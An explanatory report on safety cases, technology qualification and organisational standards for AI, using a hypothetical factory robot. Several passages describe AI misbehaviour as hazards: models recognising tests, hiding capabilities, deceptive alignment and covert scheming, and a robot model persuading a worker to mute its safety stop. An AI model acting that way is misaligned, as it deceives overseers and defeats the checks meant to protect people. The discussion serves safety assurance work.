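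They also list drawbacks of safety cases. Reviewers rely on judgement, so they may reach different decisions about similar models, and outsiders find a long confidential case harder to scrutinise than a public rule. A regulator that never has to write rules may lose the expertise to question the developer. As a compromise, they propose using safety cases for the newest models and turning the practices that work into rules for later models of similar ability.

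Most early safety cases for frontier AI use an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. The developer identifies the abilities each harm would require, sets a limit for each ability, tests the model against those limits, and leaves a margin for improvements after release. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considered this argument enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models then lacked the necessary abilities.

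The argument fails once a model crosses a limit, however good the tests were. It can also fail without any action by the developer, because users find better prompts and connect the model to new tools. Buhl and colleagues therefore describe three replacement arguments for models that could do harm.

In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards around the model would prevent the harm, and can support this by asking a skilled team to try to defeat them. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause the harm even if it had the chance. This is harder to support because a model may recognise a test and behave well for it. In a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems that have checked the model, and must then justify trusting those systems.

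In 2024, none of the three had well-established methods. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues state in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for AISI, that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They instead write partial sketches, which have to assume the results of experiments that nobody has done. A sketch cannot justify a release, but even before the model exists, it can identify the experiments a developer would need. Buhl and Sett's group conclude that a developer who cannot produce an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced model should not deploy it.

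### The BIG argument: from the use down to the model

The York researchers regard safety as a property of a system in a particular setting, so they object to beginning with the model. Their Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument begins with the effects on people and works down to the technology.

The top module is an ethical argument, centred on the claim that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected. A system that gives one group all the risk and another all the benefit would not meet this claim. The next module is the argument that the whole system is safe both inside and outside its intended operating conditions. Below that, each AI model has its own argument, which takes one form for a model trained for a single purpose and another for a general-purpose model. The two forms can be linked when a specialised model is built on a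 general one. A robot maker that adapts a general-purpose model for factory work would need both forms.

Each technical target has to trace back to a harm. In one example, a satellite uses a neural network to detect wildfires. The hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the engineers require the detection service to find 95% of the active fires the satellite records, locate each to within 200 metres, and report it within three hours. They also limit false alarms to 52 a month, the average for the existing service.

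In another example, a program learned to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Sudden changes of dose can harm the patient, and the program recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The engineers added a penalty to its training that was zero for changes up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and grew as changes exceeded that limit. After retraining, the program recommended large changes in 8% of cases. Penalizing the hazard clearly improved the program, but 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and someone would have to argue that it is acceptable.

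When a maker changes its model, it can keep the upper modules and replace the lower ones. The general-purpose module is the least developed, and it reuses the inability, control, trustworthiness and deference arguments described above. Habli and colleagues make one exception to their rule about context. They want developers to show, before anyone knows where a general-purpose model will be used, that it lacks certain behaviours, such as hiding its capabilities during testing.

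### Templates for missing answers and changing models

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and wrote reusable outlines for recurring problems in AI. They found that authors often claim a system is "no worse than" another without establishing whether the other is safe, and that at most a tenth of the studies link their claims to monitoring after release.

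One outline covers systems with no ground truth, meaning no agreed correct answer to test against. The developer picks an accepted comparator, justifies the choice, and shows that the new system is not worse than the comparator by more than a stated margin. Because nobody can measure correctness, the tests measure substitutes, such as how stable the answers are when someone rewords the question or how well the system withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail.

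Lee and colleagues tried this on a government office where two officials score each bid for a contract. A language model replaced one official for 200 invented bids. The two humans were inconsistent with each other 3.0% of the time on average, and the human and the model 2.8%. The limit was 5%. The result supports a modest claim about consistency, but it is weaker evidence about quality because two reviewers who make the same mistake still agree. The limit is also generous, because a new process with 4.9% inconsistency would meet it while being clearly worse than the old one.

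For a system that keeps changing, the top claim becomes "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports it with a controlled procedure for making and reversing updates, a comparison with the previous version, and safety indicators that stay within preset limits. The comparison must show "no statistically significant degradation", but a small trial can miss a real decline. If a robot's rate of dropped crates doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a trial of 500 crates with each version will probably show no significant difference. Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed to be 5% worse than the one before, after ten updates the system could be 63% worse than the version the assessor approved. A fixed margin measured against the approved version would prevent this.

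### What safety engineers find missing

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) question whether frontier AI safety cases are safety cases in the established sense. Developers and researchers justify them by pointing to nuclear power and aviation. But those industries used safety cases together with a set of working methods, and an AI developer who omits these methods cannot claim the industries' record of success.

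Their main complaint is that most frontier safety cases are written for a finished model at release, whereas safety engineers start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. In effect, the developer argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engine makers test their engines by firing birds at them, but the engines are safe mainly because of design decisions made years earlier. The equivalent decisions for AI include which data to leave out of training and whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read. They also object to writing a separate case for each stage, such as initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

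Feakins and colleagues also find hazard identification inconsistent. One influential framework covers only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They ask when a badly specified goal, a well-known hazard, would begin to count under that definition. The definition excludes lesser harms, such as a model flattering a vulnerable user.

Engineers usually try to design a hazard out before they try to limit it. Feakins and colleagues also apply this order to a model that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The model gets the dangerous knowledge from its training data, and the developer cannot remove all of it. Training on human feedback makes the model refuse many requests, but it works imperfectly, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner then has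 to accept the remaining risks, including the side effect that human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter. A hazard log records each hazard and who must act on it.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this British principle, a risk owner may stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They acknowledge that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears infinite, and suggest that ALARP helps with this problem. This is unconvincing, because no cost is disproportionate to avoiding an infinite harm. Buhl and Sett's group note that other industries apply ALARP only to risks below a maximum permitted level. Frontier AI would need such a limit first. Feakins and colleagues recognise that the field lacks standards from which developers could derive specific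 safety requirements, and they suggest an equivalent of safety integrity levels.

Some of their criticisms concern the argument itself. In one published template, the developer supports the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack with evidence but never explains why that evidence is sufficient. They also oppose turning successful arguments into fixed rules, because this gives up the flexibility that justified safety cases. That objection also applies to Buhl and Sett's compromise, although older models may be understood well enough for fixed rules to work.

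Their worked case starts from the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two hazardous events: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing some other aim. For each, they make separate arguments about the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and attach evidence to every goal. The CBRN argument relies on several controls rather than on the model's ignorance, so it does not fail just because the model learns something dangerous.

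The case does less to improve the treatment of deceptive alignment, because much of the evidence still comes from watching how models behave. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, who used training to cut the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing other aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The tests would show the same improvement if the models had learned to hide their scheming better. The comparison with engines is also imperfect. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave, but nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its training data as accurately. Tests after training therefore have to count for more in AI than in aviation, even in a case that begins early.

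### The factory robot's safety case, before and after a new model

Suppose the humanoid robot's maker has built the separate protective stop, balance controller and speed limiter described earlier. The top-level claim in the maker's safety case is that the robot is acceptably safe for carrying crates and loading presses in this factory. The maker then replaces the general-purpose model with one of a new design and changes nothing else.

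| Claim | Evidence with the present model | Status with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The maker has identified the ways the robot could injure someone here | Hazard analysis, accident records, interviews with workers | Needs new evidence: the model may attempt new actions |
| The robot stops before touching a person, whatever the model commands | Scanner certificates, stopping tests at top speed and full load | Still supported: the model plays no part in the stop |
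| The model cannot disable the stop or raise the speed limit | Wiring and software connections, attempts to break through them | Still supported, if the connections are the same |
| The robot drops fewer than one crate in 10,000 | 30,000 carries without a drop | Needs new evidence: repeat the trial |
| The robot will not climb onto a press, because its model cannot plan a climb | Trials in which it failed every time | Void: the new model can climb |
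| The robot pauses before mishandling a part | Tests of a warning signal inside the present model | Void: the new design has no such signal |
| Workers know how to behave near the robot | Training records, observation during shifts | Needs new evidence: the robot moves differently |
| The maker can notice a rise in near misses and restore the old model | Reporting procedure, a rehearsal | Still supported, while the old model remains available |

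The top-level claim is unsupported until the maker has dealt with every open row. If a claim needs new evidence, the maker can rerun the old test. The crate trial is long because a robot that dropped an average of one crate in 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of carrying 30,000 without a drop.

A claim that has become void needs a new argument. The claim about climbing is a small-scale inability argument, and it fails for the reason Buhl and Sett's group gave. The maker could replace it with a control argument by having the balance controller limit how high a foot may rise. That argument would also hold for the model after next, so a maker who expects to change models has good reason to use it from the start.

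Like any hazard list, the table omits hazards nobody has thought of, so a safety case can be wrong even when every claim in it is supported.

### Confirmation bias

The best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. The RAF lost one over Afghanistan in 2006, a year after a safety case for the type was completed. The case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000. According to Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it missed the key dangers, and those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety", including routine outsourcing to industry and too little involvement of the people who operated the aircraft.

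Leveson, the MIT safety engineer, believes the method encourages such failures. She set out her objections in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among them, meaning that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Leveson (2014) argued in *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, that a compulsory process avoids this bias because the developer does not select what the regulator sees. Ladkin (2014) replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from the same bias.

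Leveson is right that compulsory steps protect against selective evidence, and UL 4600 includes some for that reason. But nobody knows which steps will reveal the hazards of a system whose form is unknown. The committee that chooses the steps can also be biased, and its reasoning is harder to challenge if it was never written down.

Some supporters of safety cases, including Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, find the charge of confirmation bias credible, though they reject other criticisms, such as the belief that engineers only ever write the case at the end. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a case free of this bias. The proposed responses therefore aim to expose the bias by requiring someone to look for evidence against the safety claim.

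*Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls such evidence a "defeater". A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a film of the robot striking someone. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of calling a drone safe because its last 100 flights went well. A drone that fails on 3% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure. It was similarly easy to assume that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years.

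*Assurance 2.0* also recommends measuring how well the evidence fits the opposite claim. A simple way is to divide the probability of the evidence if the system is safe by its probability if the system is unsafe. Suppose 99% of safe robots pass a test, but so do 90% of unsafe ones. The ratio is 1.1, and an assessor who began with even odds should be only 52% confident that a robot is safe after it passes. If just 5% of unsafe robots passed, the ratio would be about 20 and the confidence 95%. The calculation is useful even when the probabilities are rough, because a biased team can present a pass as equally good news in both cases.

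A reviewer can also write a counter case, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes as an attempt to refute the claim. For the factory robot, a reviewer might attack the claim that the model cannot disable the stop. The wiring blocks a direct command, but the new model talks fluently and could tell a hurried worker that the stop is faulty and ask them to mute it. The maker's evidence covers cables and software but not persuasion, so the claim marked "still supported" in the table would need new evidence too.

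In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat a case as incomplete until its team has refuted each defeater (a reason to doubt the case) or accepted it as a remaining doubt. They also propose a way to decide which defeaters to tackle first, since frontier AI teams work under heavy time pressure. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently, and designed a standard form for recording them.

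A safety case helps little if only the people who wrote it check it. AISI proposes that a separate team look for flaws in the case before it reaches the decision-maker, with the power to send it back. Finding no flaws is reassuring only to the extent that the team had the skill and incentive to find them, so AISI would require evidence of both.

It is uncertain whether safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and Sett's group found little empirical evidence that they do, although most practitioners consider them effective, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. As with other safety methods, their effect is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and no regulator has tested safety cases by requiring them in one industry but not in a similar one.

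## Qualifying a new technology step by step

A safety case sets out an argument, but the developer still has to find the evidence for it. DNV of Norway, Bureau Veritas of France and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) have a routine for this, because customers regularly bring them equipment that no standard covers. All three are classification societies, which inspect ships and offshore platforms against their own rules. When an inventor brings them a tidal turbine or a pipe made of a new plastic, their engineers divide it into parts, rank the parts by how new they are, and collect evidence on each way a new part could fail. They only need to check familiar parts against existing standards.

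The routine is called technology qualification, which DNV's *Technology Qualification* (2021) defines as gathering proof that a new technology will work "within specified limits with an acceptable level of confidence". DNV's procedure, DNV-RP-A203, is a "recommended practice", meaning guidance the company itself publishes. It is meant to ensure that the failure modes and the activities for investigating them are "relevant and complete" (DNV, 2019), though completeness is much harder to achieve for a general-purpose AI model than for a pipe.

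### The steps of DNV-RP-A203

The table follows DNV's flowchart and the short description of each step in the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Qualification of new technology and barrier elements for use in P&A* (2022), a guide for companies that plug and abandon old wells. The example is a hypothetical valve that shuts an oil well in an emergency.

| Step | What the engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
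| Qualification basis | Describe the technology, its functions, its intended use and the targets it must meet | The valve must close within ten seconds, at 100 °C, throughout a 20-year life |
| Technology assessment | Break the technology into elements, rate how new each one is, and look for obstacles that would rule it out | The spring and housing are proven; the seal is a new polymer |
| Threat assessment | Identify failure modes and their risks | The seal hardens and leaks; sand jams the flap |
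| Qualification plan | Choose activities that address those risks | Age seals in hot oil; close the valve in sandy fluid |
| Execution | Collect evidence from experience, calculation and tests | Run the tests and record every leak |
| Performance assessment | Compare the evidence with the qualification basis | Does an aged seal still leak less than the limit? |

If the evidence falls short, the engineers modify the design and go through the affected steps again.

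According to DNV, as reported in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, nobody can plan a relevant qualification without first identifying the failure modes. Every test should trace back to a failure mode, but NZTC's *Well P&A Technology Qualification Framework Guidance*, which covers new materials for sealing oil and gas wells, says it is unclear how consistently engineers do this.

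Engineers spend the most effort on the worst risks. Under Bureau Veritas' *Risk Based Qualification of New Technology* (2020), they score each possible failure from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, then look up the combination in a grid to find how critical the failure is. A failure that could kill several people counts as moderately critical even if engineers expect it less than once in 10,000 years.

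The valve also shows why the method works well for mechanical parts. Engineers can't test a seal for 20 years before selling it, so they speed up its ageing. Under Bureau Veritas' guidance, they define the environment, identify what degrades the material, find a factor that accelerates the degradation, and choose something to measure, such as remaining strength. If the reaction that hardens the seal doubles in speed with every 10 °C rise, it runs 16 times as fast at 140 °C as at 100 °C, so a 15-month test at 140 °C represents 20 years of service at 100 °C. The result is only valid if the seal fails in the same way at both temperatures, which a chemist can check.

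### Rating novelty

Engineers rate novelty on two scales, because a proven part can fail in a new setting. IEC's *Marine energy* (2020), the specification IEC TS 62600-4, combines them like this for wave and tidal power:

| Application | Validated technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| New | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |

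Validated technology has a documented record in a defined environment, and engineers know how it fails. Technology with limited field history has worked in only a few applications or conditions. Unproven technology has no record, and nobody knows well how it fails. The classes range from 1, with no new technical uncertainties, to 4, with "demanding new technical risks". RP-A203 has a similar table, and CCS Norway's *Developing Longship key lessons learned*, on a Norwegian carbon capture and storage project, notes that everything outside its lowest category needs qualification.

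An engineer can apply this table to a technology whose inner workings nobody has described, because the rating depends on the technology's record. Any radically new AI design will start in the right-hand column, much as it would start in class III under TR 5469. The rating shows where evidence is missing, but the engineer still has to work out how to get it.

Other organisations vary the scheme:

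- Bureau Veritas numbers its ratings from 0 to 3 and adds a column for designs "extrapolated from proven" technology. Unproven technology gets the highest rating in any application. Each rating also sets a level of effort: engineering studies at 1, tests as well at 2, and a combination of different tests at 3.
- ABS's *New Technology Qualification* (2018) describes five stages, from feasibility to operation. ABS issues a statement of maturity at each, so a vendor can show customers how far the technology has come before it is finished.
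- IEC's process ends with a qualification plan that lists the actions needed for certification. A company that has completed the process has not yet shown that its turbine works.

### The factory robot's novelty ratings

The humanoid robot's maker could use IEC's table at installation and again two years later, when the maker replaces the robot's general-purpose model. Suppose the robot has worked in the factory for those two years, and the new model has run only in its supplier's laboratory.

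| Element | At installation, with the present model | Two years later, with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | Validated, known application: class 1 | Class 1 |
| Laser scanners and stop logic | Validated, but new on a two-legged machine: class 2 | Validated, known application: class 1, if speed and load stay within the old limits |
| Balance controller | Limited history, new application: class 3 | Limited history, known application: class 2 |
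| General-purpose model | Limited history, new application: class 3 | Unproven: class 3 or class 4 |

The replacement's class depends on whether its application is known. The factory, crates and presses are the same, which suggests class 3, but IEC's definition of an application includes the operating parameters, and the robot would exceed its old ones if the model made it climb onto a press to clear a jam. The table assumes that people choose the application and engineers then supply the technology, whereas a general-purpose model partly determines what the robot is used for. The maker should therefore choose class 4 unless something outside the model, such as a limit on how high the robot can lift its feet, keeps it to its old tasks. Under Bureau Veritas' table, the replacement gets the highest rating whether or not its application is known.

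A supplier could still argue that its new model is an extrapolation from a proven one. If that argument were accepted and the conditions were similar, Bureau Veritas' rating would fall to 2 and the supplier would face fewer tests. The argument is weak for a model of a different design, but it could succeed for a larger version of the current model, even though a larger model may have new abilities.

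A combination of proven parts can also be new. Bureau Veritas suggests lowering a part's technology readiness level, a score from 1 (basic research) to 9 (long operation over the full range of conditions), when engineers have little experience of connecting it to the rest. They multiply the level by 0.33 plus 0.17 times an integration score from 1 to 4. Laser scanners at level 9 with an integration score of 2 would drop to 9 × 0.67, or about 6. They would then count as having "limited references" until the maker had demonstrated them on this robot. The arithmetic is only a convention, since readiness levels are ranks and multiplying them has no physical meaning, but it helps prevent makers from assuming that a machine is proven because all its parts are.

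### Where the breakdown stops

Technology qualification relies on tracing each failure to a part and a cause. Engineers can do this for the robot's scanners, motors and computers, but not inside the general-purpose model, where the same trained numbers help to recognise people, interpret instructions and plan steps. The ability to climb is not contained in a separate part that engineers could remove or test by itself.

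The lists of failure modes may also fail to prompt engineers to consider unexpected actions. Bureau Veritas gives 32 typical failure modes, such as "fails to close", "internal leakage" and "erratic operation", plus an open entry for anything else. They mostly describe a component that does its job badly or at the wrong time. A robot that climbs onto a press is competently doing something its engineers were never asked to consider. They could record this as "inadvertent operation", but only if they had already thought of it.

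Accelerated ageing has no equivalent for a model either, because running its computer hotter will not make its mistakes appear sooner. Testers can find failures sooner by searching for inputs that cause them, but this doesn't measure how often such inputs will occur in the factory.

The objection is weaker for functions that somebody has specified. Bureau Veritas' engineers list a system's functions before they look for failures, and they allow one component to serve several functions. They could examine how often the robot's model misses a person, misplaces a foot or misreads an instruction without finding a separate component for each function. The method also suits a network with one narrow task, such as estimating distances in a warehouse, because it has few functions to list.

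Like AI, the new well-sealing materials covered in NZTC's guidance have properties that become fully evident only in use. The usual path from concept to prototype to deployment did not fit these materials, so NZTC redefined the readiness levels for them. Engineers do know beforehand which properties matter in a plug, because its job is to seal the well permanently, whereas there is no similarly short list of properties that matter in a general-purpose model.

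*Additive manufacturing* (2017), a guideline from DNV (then DNV GL) that applies RP-A203 to 3D-printed ship parts, notes that engineers cannot rely on statistics from large production runs and that secrecy about software hinders certification. It expects engineers to rely instead on validated models, probabilistic methods and similarities between parts. Evidence about one bracket can reasonably be applied to another printed from the same powder on the same machine, but nobody has established which similarities would justify transferring evidence between AI models of different designs.

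### How Norway accepts the method, and its limits for AI

In Norway, Section 9 of the petroleum Facilities Regulations requires companies that use new technology to set criteria for developing, testing and using it. The criteria must represent the real conditions of use, and the qualification must demonstrate that the technology can meet the applicable requirements. The regulator's guidelines name RP-A203 as a suitable method. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that follows them can normally assume that it complies. A company that chooses another method must document that it is at least as good. Harmonised European standards have a similar effect, but RP-A203 is a private company's document.

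The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) has a parallel rule, *Qualification and use of new technology and new methods*, with the same wording on criteria, and it also accepts RP-A203. Havtil explains there that new technology can include "known products used in a new way". On that reading, a language model that office workers have used for years would be new technology if a company connected it to a drilling rig.

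Havtil commissioned DNV to review the risks of AI in the petroleum industry. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), the resulting review, concludes that RP-A203 applies to AI but is not sufficient alone. RP-A203 concentrates on physical components and has little guidance on software. Adding AI can also change the protection a whole operation needs. For example, if people can no longer tell when a control system has gone wrong, the operator may have to replace a manual shutdown with an automatic one, which requires more sensors and more complex logic. Markussen leads DNV's technology qualification practice, so he had little commercial reason to understate what RP-A203 can do, although the review also points readers to DNV's newer guidance on AI.

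The reviewers also argue that engineers have to qualify an AI model against the requirements of the whole system, rather than as an independent module. Those requirements include informing users about the quality of the system's information.

The reviewers prefer to rely on barriers outside the AI, such as an independent shutdown or keeping people out of the area. The Norwegian industry usually takes this approach, which assumes that control systems will sometimes fail. Aviation and the car industry more often have to build a control system that must not fail, which the reviewers consider by far the most demanding approach.

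Barriers need a reliable way to detect trouble, and the safety standards cited in the Norwegian rules limit how much engineers can rely on a human operator for this. Engineers must assume that a control system not developed to a safety integrity level (SIL) will have a dangerous undetected fault more than once in ten years. They should also assume that a barrier activated by a person reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most. Under these assumptions, a dangerous event happens about once in 100 years at best. If the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years, automatic protection must reduce the risk by a further factor of at least 100, which requires a safety function at about SIL 2. As long as these conditions hold, the calculation is the same whatever AI the control system contains, so a company can do it before choosing the model.

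Markussen and colleagues also found a problem with regression testing, which they leave for the industry to solve. Some AI systems give different results for identical inputs, so a changed result does not necessarily mean that a modification broke something. Testers could run each test many times and compare failure rates, but this would cost more.

### DNV's method for AI-enabled systems

DNV had already published a separate recommended practice for AI, DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023). It describes how to develop requirements for a particular system and show that the system meets them throughout its life. It draws on Safety 4.0, a research project in which DNV worked with oil companies, suppliers and two universities on introducing new subsea technology. Safety 4.0 dealt with whole systems and software risks in more depth than RP-A203 does, though it was not about AI.

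The assessment starts with a model of the whole system, covering the AI, other software, machinery, people and surroundings. For the humanoid robot, the model would include the hurried worker who might ask the robot to clear a jam. Engineers then connect claims to evidence in a structured argument, as they would in a safety case.

Several companies usually share responsibility for an AI system, so each carries out the process for its own part and produces an "assurance module". Hafver explains that "assurance contracts" keep the modules consistent. Suppose the supplier of the robot's model claims that the model recognises crates correctly in 99.9% of images if the light is above a stated level. The robot maker uses that figure to calculate how often the robot will drop something, and the factory commits to keeping the aisles bright enough. If the supplier changes the model but the figure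 still holds under the same lighting, the factory's module can stay as it is. If the new model needs more light, the contract shows who has to act.

The evidence also needs to be renewed regularly, because developers retrain models and operating conditions change. A published contract could help by identifying which claims to check after an update.

DNV defended this approach in a March 2026 position paper. The company's summary, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, holds that methods for managing AI risks already exist but must be combined with the routines developers use to update and monitor their models. "Creating trustworthy artificial intelligence does not require us to start from zero," said Christian Agrell, who directs DNV's work on AI assurance, in the announcement (DNV, 2026). The company accepts that a single assessment before use is insufficient, and that examining the AI component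 alone cannot reveal every risk. To answer the objection about decomposition, it proposes to model both the parts and their interactions, and to include uncertainty in the risk assessment.

This answer is persuasive for the factory robot. The system model focuses on people and machinery, whose hazards engineers understand, and independent barriers limit the damage from behaviour that nobody foresaw. But a system model contains only the behaviour that engineers thought to include, so it cannot by itself solve the problem of unknown abilities. Engineers can record that the replacement model may do something unexpected, and this may justify wider safety margins, but they still won't know what to guard against.

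Contracts have a similar limit. A supplier can measure how often a model recognises crates, but cannot establish from a few thousand tests that the model will never try to climb. Contracts about a general-purpose model are therefore most useful where another component, such as the balance controller, can enforce them.

General-purpose AI is even harder to qualify, because the qualification basis has to state an intended use and specified limits, and the developer of a model that anyone can use online cannot state either very precisely. A company could qualify one application, such as an assistant that drafts maintenance plans for an oil platform, but the evidence would be of little use in qualifying the same model to manage a bank's payments, where no simple physical barrier is available.

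### The record so far

DNV's *Technology qualification* says that DNV has used RP-A203 to qualify more than 120 technologies. It mentions downhole safety valves and tidal energy systems, but no AI. The number shows that customers accept the method, but not how often qualified equipment later failed or whether it failed less than equipment that hadn't been qualified.

No published qualification of an AI system appears to compare test results with acceptance criteria set beforehand. Markussen and colleagues include an example of AI that predicts when drilling equipment will need maintenance, but they list only expected benefits and challenges. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a certification proposal from TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz, contains an audit catalogue for machine learning, which at that stage applied only to low-risk systems trained on examples with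 known answers. Companies may have qualified AI systems but kept the reports confidential.

The organisations that recommend technology qualification also sell it. DNV's *Technology qualification for energy* offers both to help clients carry out their plans and to witness the tests as an independent third party, which raises the question of how independent a paid assessor can be. A published AI qualification that included its failures would be better evidence for the method than the position paper. Ideally, it would cover one replacement of the model, because RP-0671's main practical promise is that an assessor can keep the evidence that still holds after such a change and renew the rest.

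## Assessing the developer's organisation and processes

Supporters of management-system standards, which set requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, propose assessing the developer, because nobody can qualify a model before it is finished. An assessor can already visit the developer, interview its staff and read the records of its past releases. The assessment would examine how the developer looks for risks, who is responsible for them, what records it keeps, and who can stop a release.

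Assessments of a developer's organisation and processes assume that its decisions largely determine how dangerous its models are. Amodei (2026) defends this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that whether people can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them, and that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in the idea that careful companies can make AI safe. But the assumption is useful even if it is only partly true, because if carelessness causes some accidents, an assessor who can recognise a careless developer can prevent some of them.

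An assessment may need to cover several organisations. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends giving each risk task to the company with the best information and ability to do it. For the factory robot, the model's supplier would test for dangerous abilities. The robot maker, which knows about presses and crates, would request any further information it needs.

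### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) distinguishes process and management standards from standards for testing products and measuring their performance. ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the first category.

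The organisation first defines which of its activities the management system covers. Its top managers set a policy on AI and assign responsibilities. The organisation then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI risks against them, and decides how to treat each one. It must also assess the possible consequences for individuals and society, which a company thinking mainly of its own losses might leave out. It repeats these assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change, which would normally include a new model design. It also has to audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

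An annex lists 38 controls, including a way for staff to report concerns, documented testing, and logs of what a system does in use. A company may leave out a control if it gives its reasons in a document called a statement of applicability.

In a certification audit, the auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready for a visit, then visit to check whether staff follow them. If the company passes, its certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year for a shorter check. A developer could therefore release a model with a new design a month after a visit, and the auditors might not return for another eleven months.

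Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a developer made 40 releases in a year and skipped its own safety review for four of them. An auditor who picks ten releases at random has about a 30% chance of missing all four.

The certificate gives no direct evidence about any particular model, because the auditors do not run the model. They check that the company tested it as planned and dealt with the results. Two certified companies can still have very different ideas of acceptable risk. Because of these limits, the international rules for certifiers forbid certified companies to put the certification mark on a product, or to use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

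### The EU code of practice and its stop rule

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about what a developer has to do. It gives providers a way to comply with part of the AI Act. The European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, and Meta refused to sign eight days later, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. The law firm says signing brings a presumption of compliance, but under the code's own text, in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

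The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters expected it to cover five to fifteen companies, according to their statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each signatory writes a framework describing how it manages "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. For most of these risks, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, at least one of which the model has not reached. It then decides, with a safety margin, whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue developing, selling or using the model only if they are.

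Several measures in the chapter deal with systems whose form is unknown:

- Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, as well as tests for known dangers.
- Measure 1.3 requires the company to reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. One example is a change in development methods that could make a model's risks unacceptable.
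- Measure 7.2 requires the company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would stop being valid.
- Measure 7.5 requires it to report material changes in the risks, for which a novel architecture that markedly improves a model's abilities may be relevant.

These measures do not depend on any particular kind of AI. One exemption is less reassuring. A company can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from immaterial increases, and the company must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. With an unfamiliar design, the company may know of no such difference because nobody has studied the design for long. The code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for such uncertainty but lets the company choose it.

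### Who carries the risk under Commitment 8

Commitment 8 concerns the people who run this process. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. Under the code, a company is presumed to meet the measure if it adopts the arrangement in the last column, as appropriate for its risks.

| Responsibility | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
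| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Give the board grounds for confidence that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside help as appropriate |

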